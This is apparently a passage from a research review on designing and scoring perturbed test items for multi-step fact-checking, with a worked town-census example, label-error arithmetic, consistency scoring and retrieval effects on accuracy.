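| *Break, Perturb, Build* | Steps of a question | A rule or a reading model | Three crowdworkers judge each question in a sample | 85–90% | None (most models train on the original questions) |
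| RACE | The evidence, then the claim | A trained classifier | Three students rate claims made from 60 items | – | None (the model trains on labelled claims) |
| *When Verification Fails* | An inconspicuous part of a claim | The language model that plants the error | One author reads every claim | 84–87% | Decide whether the evidence supports the claim |
| *MQuAKE* | Facts in a chain | The changed chain of facts | A later audit | 67% with all edits in force | Depends on the editing method |
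| *CRiT-QA* | Every answer in a chain, and the passages | A language model | No human check reported | – | Answer only from the passages |
| *MultiHoax* | A premise of a question | The person who writes the question | A second reviewer | – | The question presents the premise as fact |

Geva and colleagues generated their questions in 2021 with models that are tiny by present standards, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini in 2026, yet the share of valid items is nearly the same. Newer models may still be better at writing test items, because hiding a flaw in a claim is much harder than adding "more than 1,000" to a question. Both results suggest that a tester should expect to throw away at least one generated item in ten.

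The 67% for *MQuAKE* measures something else, because its contradictions arise only between items.

### Certain labels and realistic text

Answers are most reliable when a formula or program produces them, but the text in these tests is often artificial, like the chains of made-up words. *NumPert* uses real claims, but some of the verdicts depend on judgement, such as whether $330,000 is close enough to $300,000.

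Careful editing of real text can achieve both, but it is slow. Each document in *MemoReason* took about two hours. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that simple questions written by people also need a lot of checking. Their test has several versions of each elementary task, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They started with 315 sets of questions and dropped 64 because too few people could solve the first question. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251, or 46%, for problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong answer key, or a version that had changed the task.

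A test can also use changes that really happened, as VitaminC and MQuAKE-T do, because the new facts already fit together. But the tester can't choose what changes, and a newer model may have learned the updated facts in training.

For claims with numbers, a tester can keep the realistic text and use a formula only for the part that changes.

### Four versions of the town claim

The original claim was "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew from 40,000 to 50,000 people, a rise of 25%, faster than the national 10%." The evidence, which is the town's 2010 and 2020 censuses and a national report, supports every part of it. A valid version must have one correct verdict, carry the change through to the parts that depend on it, contain no contradiction that a reader could spot without the evidence, and still require every step.

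Suppose the tester raises the 2020 count in the claim from 50,000 to 60,000 and updates the percentage: "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew from 40,000 to 60,000 people, a rise of 50%, faster than the national 10%." The count and the percentage are now false, but the comparison is still true because the actual rise of 25% is more than 10%. The correct verdict is "refuted", but a reader can reach it from the 2020 census alone.

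This version is more useful if the model has to judge each part separately. The right answers are true for the 2010 count, the national rate and the comparison, and false for the 2020 count and the percentage. A model that finds one error and then rejects everything that depends on it will get the comparison wrong.

Lowering the count in the claim from 50,000 to 42,000 forces two more changes, because the rise is now 5%, which is less than the national 10%. The claim becomes "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew from 40,000 to 42,000 people, a rise of 5%, slower than the national 10%." Three parts are false, and the 2020 census is again enough to refute the claim.

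Not every low number works. At 44,000 the town grows by exactly 10%, the same rate as the country. At 43,900 it grows by 9.75%, which rounds to 10%, so the verdict depends on the rounding rule. Below 40,000 the population falls, and the words "grew" and "rise" are wrong as well.

The tester can instead leave the claim alone and lower the 2020 census count in the evidence to 42,000. The same three parts of the claim are then false. The claim's wording and length haven't changed, so they can't explain a change in the model's verdict.

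The tester has to make the documents consistent with the changed fact. If the census table has a column for growth since 2010, the tester must change its 25% to 5%. A sentence that calls the town one of the fastest-growing in the region may have to be cut. The tester also has to tell the model to treat the documents as true. Otherwise, a model that has learned the real count could reasonably dispute the changed one.

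To make the false claim about 42,000 people true while keeping the real evidence, the tester must correct the count, the percentage and the comparison. Correcting only the count gives "from 40,000 to 50,000 people, a rise of 5%, slower than the national 10%", which is still false and now contradicts itself. Correcting the percentage too gives "a rise of 25%, slower than the national 10%", which is also impossible.

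With k errors, the number of ways to correct at least one of them is

2ᵏ − 1

and only one of these makes the claim true. For three errors, that is one way out of seven.

It is often easier to change the evidence. Changing the census count to 42,000, along with any figures in the evidence that depend on it, makes the false claim true. This works because the parts of the claim already agree with each other. It would not fix a claim that misleads by leaving something out, like the one about the tax plan.

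Here is how the four versions meet the conditions:

| Version | One correct verdict | Dependent parts follow | No visible contradiction | Every step needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim says 60,000, 50%, faster | Yes, refuted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claim says 42,000, 5%, slower | Yes, refuted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Census says 42,000, claim unchanged | Yes, refuted, if the model must trust the documents | Yes, if the tester updates every related figure | Yes | No |
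| False claim with all three errors corrected | Yes, supported | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three refuted versions fail the last condition because they print the 2020 count. Leaving out the intermediate numbers solves this. The tester can then combine two short claims with two versions of the census:

| | 2020 census says 50,000 | 2020 census says 42,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew faster than the country" | Supported | Refuted |
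| "From 2010 to 2020 the town grew more slowly than the country" | Refuted | Supported |

Every verdict in this table requires both censuses and the national report. As in the set of four suggested for RACE, neither the claim alone nor the evidence alone is enough to determine the verdict.

The short claims can hide arithmetic errors. A model that miscalculates the growth as 20% still gives the right verdict, because 20% is also more than 10%. A claim that the town's growth was "15 percentage points above the national rate" would reveal the mistake.

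### How invalid items affect a score

A small chance of error in each edit adds up. If an item needs four edits and each is valid 95% of the time, independently of the others, the share of valid items is

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

So almost one item in five is faulty, even though each edit looks reliable.

Wrong labels also limit the highest score that a good model can get. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly scores 85%. More generally, if a model's true accuracy is *a* and a share *w* of the labels is wrong, its expected score on a test with two verdicts is

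a(1 − w) + (1 − a)w

The second term accounts for wrong answers that are marked correct because they match wrong labels. With 15% wrong labels, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 78% and a perfect model scores 85%, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 7.

How do such error rates compare with the drops in the published results? If no model gets credit for faulty items, as assumed earlier for *CRiT-QA*, they could explain a whole drop from *s* to *t* if their share were

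1 − t/s

| Test and model | Before | After | Faulty share that would explain the drop | Faulty share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Break, Perturb, Build*: READER on HotpotQA | 82.2 | 54.5 | 34% | 11% |
| *GSM-Symbolic*, irrelevant clause: GPT-4o | 95.0 | 63.1 | 34% | 64% or 88% of similar clauses, according to two language models |
| *MQuAKE*, all edits in force: MeLLo with GPT-3.5 | 52.1 | 30.9 | 41% | 33% |
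| *When Verification Fails*, clinical trials: Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6 | 73.9 | 15% | 16%, removed before the test |
| *When Verification Fails*, clinical trials: GPT-5.4 | 94.1 | 88.7 | 6% | 16%, removed before the test |
| *CRiT-QA*, no distractors: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1 | 50.9 | 14% | – |

READER's drop is too large for faulty questions to explain. Geva and colleagues scored it on questions that crowdworkers had approved and on an unchecked sample with the same mix of edits. It got 58.1 on the approved questions and 54.5 on the unchecked ones, so faulty questions account for fewer than 4 of the 28 points it lost.

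Errors in *MQuAKE*'s answer key could explain most of the drop, but they probably explain less, because a system that overlooks the conflicting edit still gets credit for giving the key's wrong answer. In the clinical-trial test, faulty claims that the single reader missed could explain GPT-5.4's drop but probably not Gemini's.

A small sample may not be enough to estimate the rate of bad items precisely. If a tester reads 100 items and finds five bad ones, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. With 15 bad items out of 300, the range is 3% to 8%. A test meant to detect a drop of five points needs a sample of at least 300 items. The people reading the items should not see the intended verdicts.

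### Scoring all versions together

Consistency scoring, which gives credit only when a model gets every version of an item right, removes the benefit of always answering "false".

Kelly and colleagues used a score of this kind on 18 models, most of them released after July 2026. Their final test has 136 sets of four questions, where the four differ in details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

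C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six correct answers the chance is 100%, but with five it is already down to 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the chance of getting 16 correct answers out of 16.

The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When all 16 answers had to be correct, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. This stricter score also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score, although refusals to answer account for 4.4 of those points.

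Part of the fall from 97% to 86% follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get 16 out of 16 only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and no others would get all four questions in a set right about 89% of the time, which is close to the actual result. Publishing a baseline like this next to a consistency score is useful because readers can't otherwise tell how much of a drop to expect.

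It would also help to compare the models with people. People answered 91% of the first questions in the sets correctly, but nobody tested them on the other versions. If they did equally well on those and their errors were independent, they would get all four right 68% of the time. So the 86% doesn't show that the models are less consistent than people.

The results provide little evidence about how well models handle multi-step claims. More than half of the questions include pictures, and mistakes in reading the pictures account for 73% of the wrong answers. Only two sets test logical deduction, and two test cause and effect or hypotheticals. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model had failed while they were writing the test. On the text-only sets, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

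One result concerns changed facts. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the changed detail. So models of late 2026 still occasionally make this mistake, at least on questions chosen to provoke errors.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies errors in the answer key. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect model is marked correct on all four versions only 81% of the time, and if 15% are wrong, only 52%. A tester who scores this way needs fewer errors in the answer key than a tester who reports ordinary accuracy.

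### Steps, uncertainty and length

A verdict on the whole claim doesn't show where a model went wrong. To find the error, the tester can ask for a verdict or a value at each step and compare it with the dependency graph. If a model misreads the 2020 census figure as 52,000 and calculates a rise of 30%, it has made a reading error, but its arithmetic is correct, since (52,000 − 40,000) / 40,000 = 30%. Scoring each step based on the model's own earlier answers lets the tester measure reading and arithmetic separately.

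Asking about the steps also tells the model how to split the claim, which may make the task easier. The tester should therefore ask about the whole claim first and about the steps in a separate conversation.

Pairing the original and changed items also makes the comparison more precise. Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model gets only the original right, and *c* the number in which it gets only the changed version right. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

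√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose a model gets 180 of 200 original items right and 160 of the changed versions, with 22 items right only in the original version (b) and 2 right only in the changed version (c). The drop is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 3.5 points, so analysing the items in pairs gives a more precise estimate of the drop.

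When each item has several versions, the versions are not independent evidence. Kelly and colleagues therefore estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole sets of versions at random and recalculating the score. The 544 questions form only 136 sets, so the uncertainty is considerable. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

Changed items should also match the originals in length and difficulty. The versions of each town claim match well because they have the same number of words and similar arithmetic. If a change makes a claim longer, the tester can add a harmless phrase such as "according to official figures" to the original. For rewritten documents, the tester can compare results with those on a second rewrite that changes the wording but none of the facts, since any drop in score on that version comes from the rewriting.

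### When the model has to find the evidence

Most of the tests that use documents give the model the right ones. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps, using four collections of claims about politics, science and the climate. Two Llama 3.1 models were 14 to 22 points more accurate with the right documents (gold evidence) than with documents found by a simple word-matching search.

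Claude Opus 4.8 also received the same prompt with three kinds of evidence. AVeriTeC contains real claims from fact-checking websites, and ClimateCheck contains claims from social media.

| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Documents from the search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Gold evidence | 87.3% | 70.9% |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck. The top row suggests another problem, because Claude could judge most of the claims without reading any evidence. Gold evidence added only four correct verdicts on AVeriTeC and one on ClimateCheck. Claude may have remembered the facts or used clues in the wording.

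The wording of the claims in ClimateCheck contains clues to the answers. A simple statistical classifier given only the words of each claim got 60% right, while Llama 3.1 70B with documents from the search got 35%. Training such a classifier on some of a new test's items and testing it on the rest takes little compute and can show whether the wording reveals the answers.

The 38.1% is hard to interpret because the search found only about 13% of the relevant evidence on AVeriTeC, so Claude must often have received documents that did not settle the claim. The prompts published for the Llama models include a verdict for that situation, "not enough evidence", and Claude's prompt probably did too. But the answer key contains the verdict that follows from the gold evidence, so a model that judged the documents correctly would lose points. Such items break the first condition for validity, because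 the verdict in the key does not follow from the evidence the model has.

Letting Claude search a second time when it was unsure raised its accuracy to 47.6% on AVeriTeC but lowered it slightly, to 56.4%, on ClimateCheck. These samples are small, so a difference of two or three claims means little.

The labels are also uncertain. Two Claude models reviewed 40 verdicts that had been counted as errors, and both considered 38% of them to be labelling mistakes or debatable cases. Usmanova and colleagues therefore treat differences of less than five points as noise. The 38% is a rough figure because the two models agreed only moderately.

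Searching is likely to matter more for multi-step claims, because one missing document can prevent a verdict. If a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each of the three documents about the town, it has only a 51% chance of finding all three. A tester should record whether the model had all three before attributing a failure to its reasoning.

If a test changes the evidence, the search also has to run on a closed collection from which the tester has removed the real figure. If the tester's census gives a count of 42,000 and the model can search the web, it will find the real count of 50,000, and the item will no longer have one correct verdict. A closed collection can still be difficult to search, for instance if it includes the censuses of neighbouring towns and of earlier decades.
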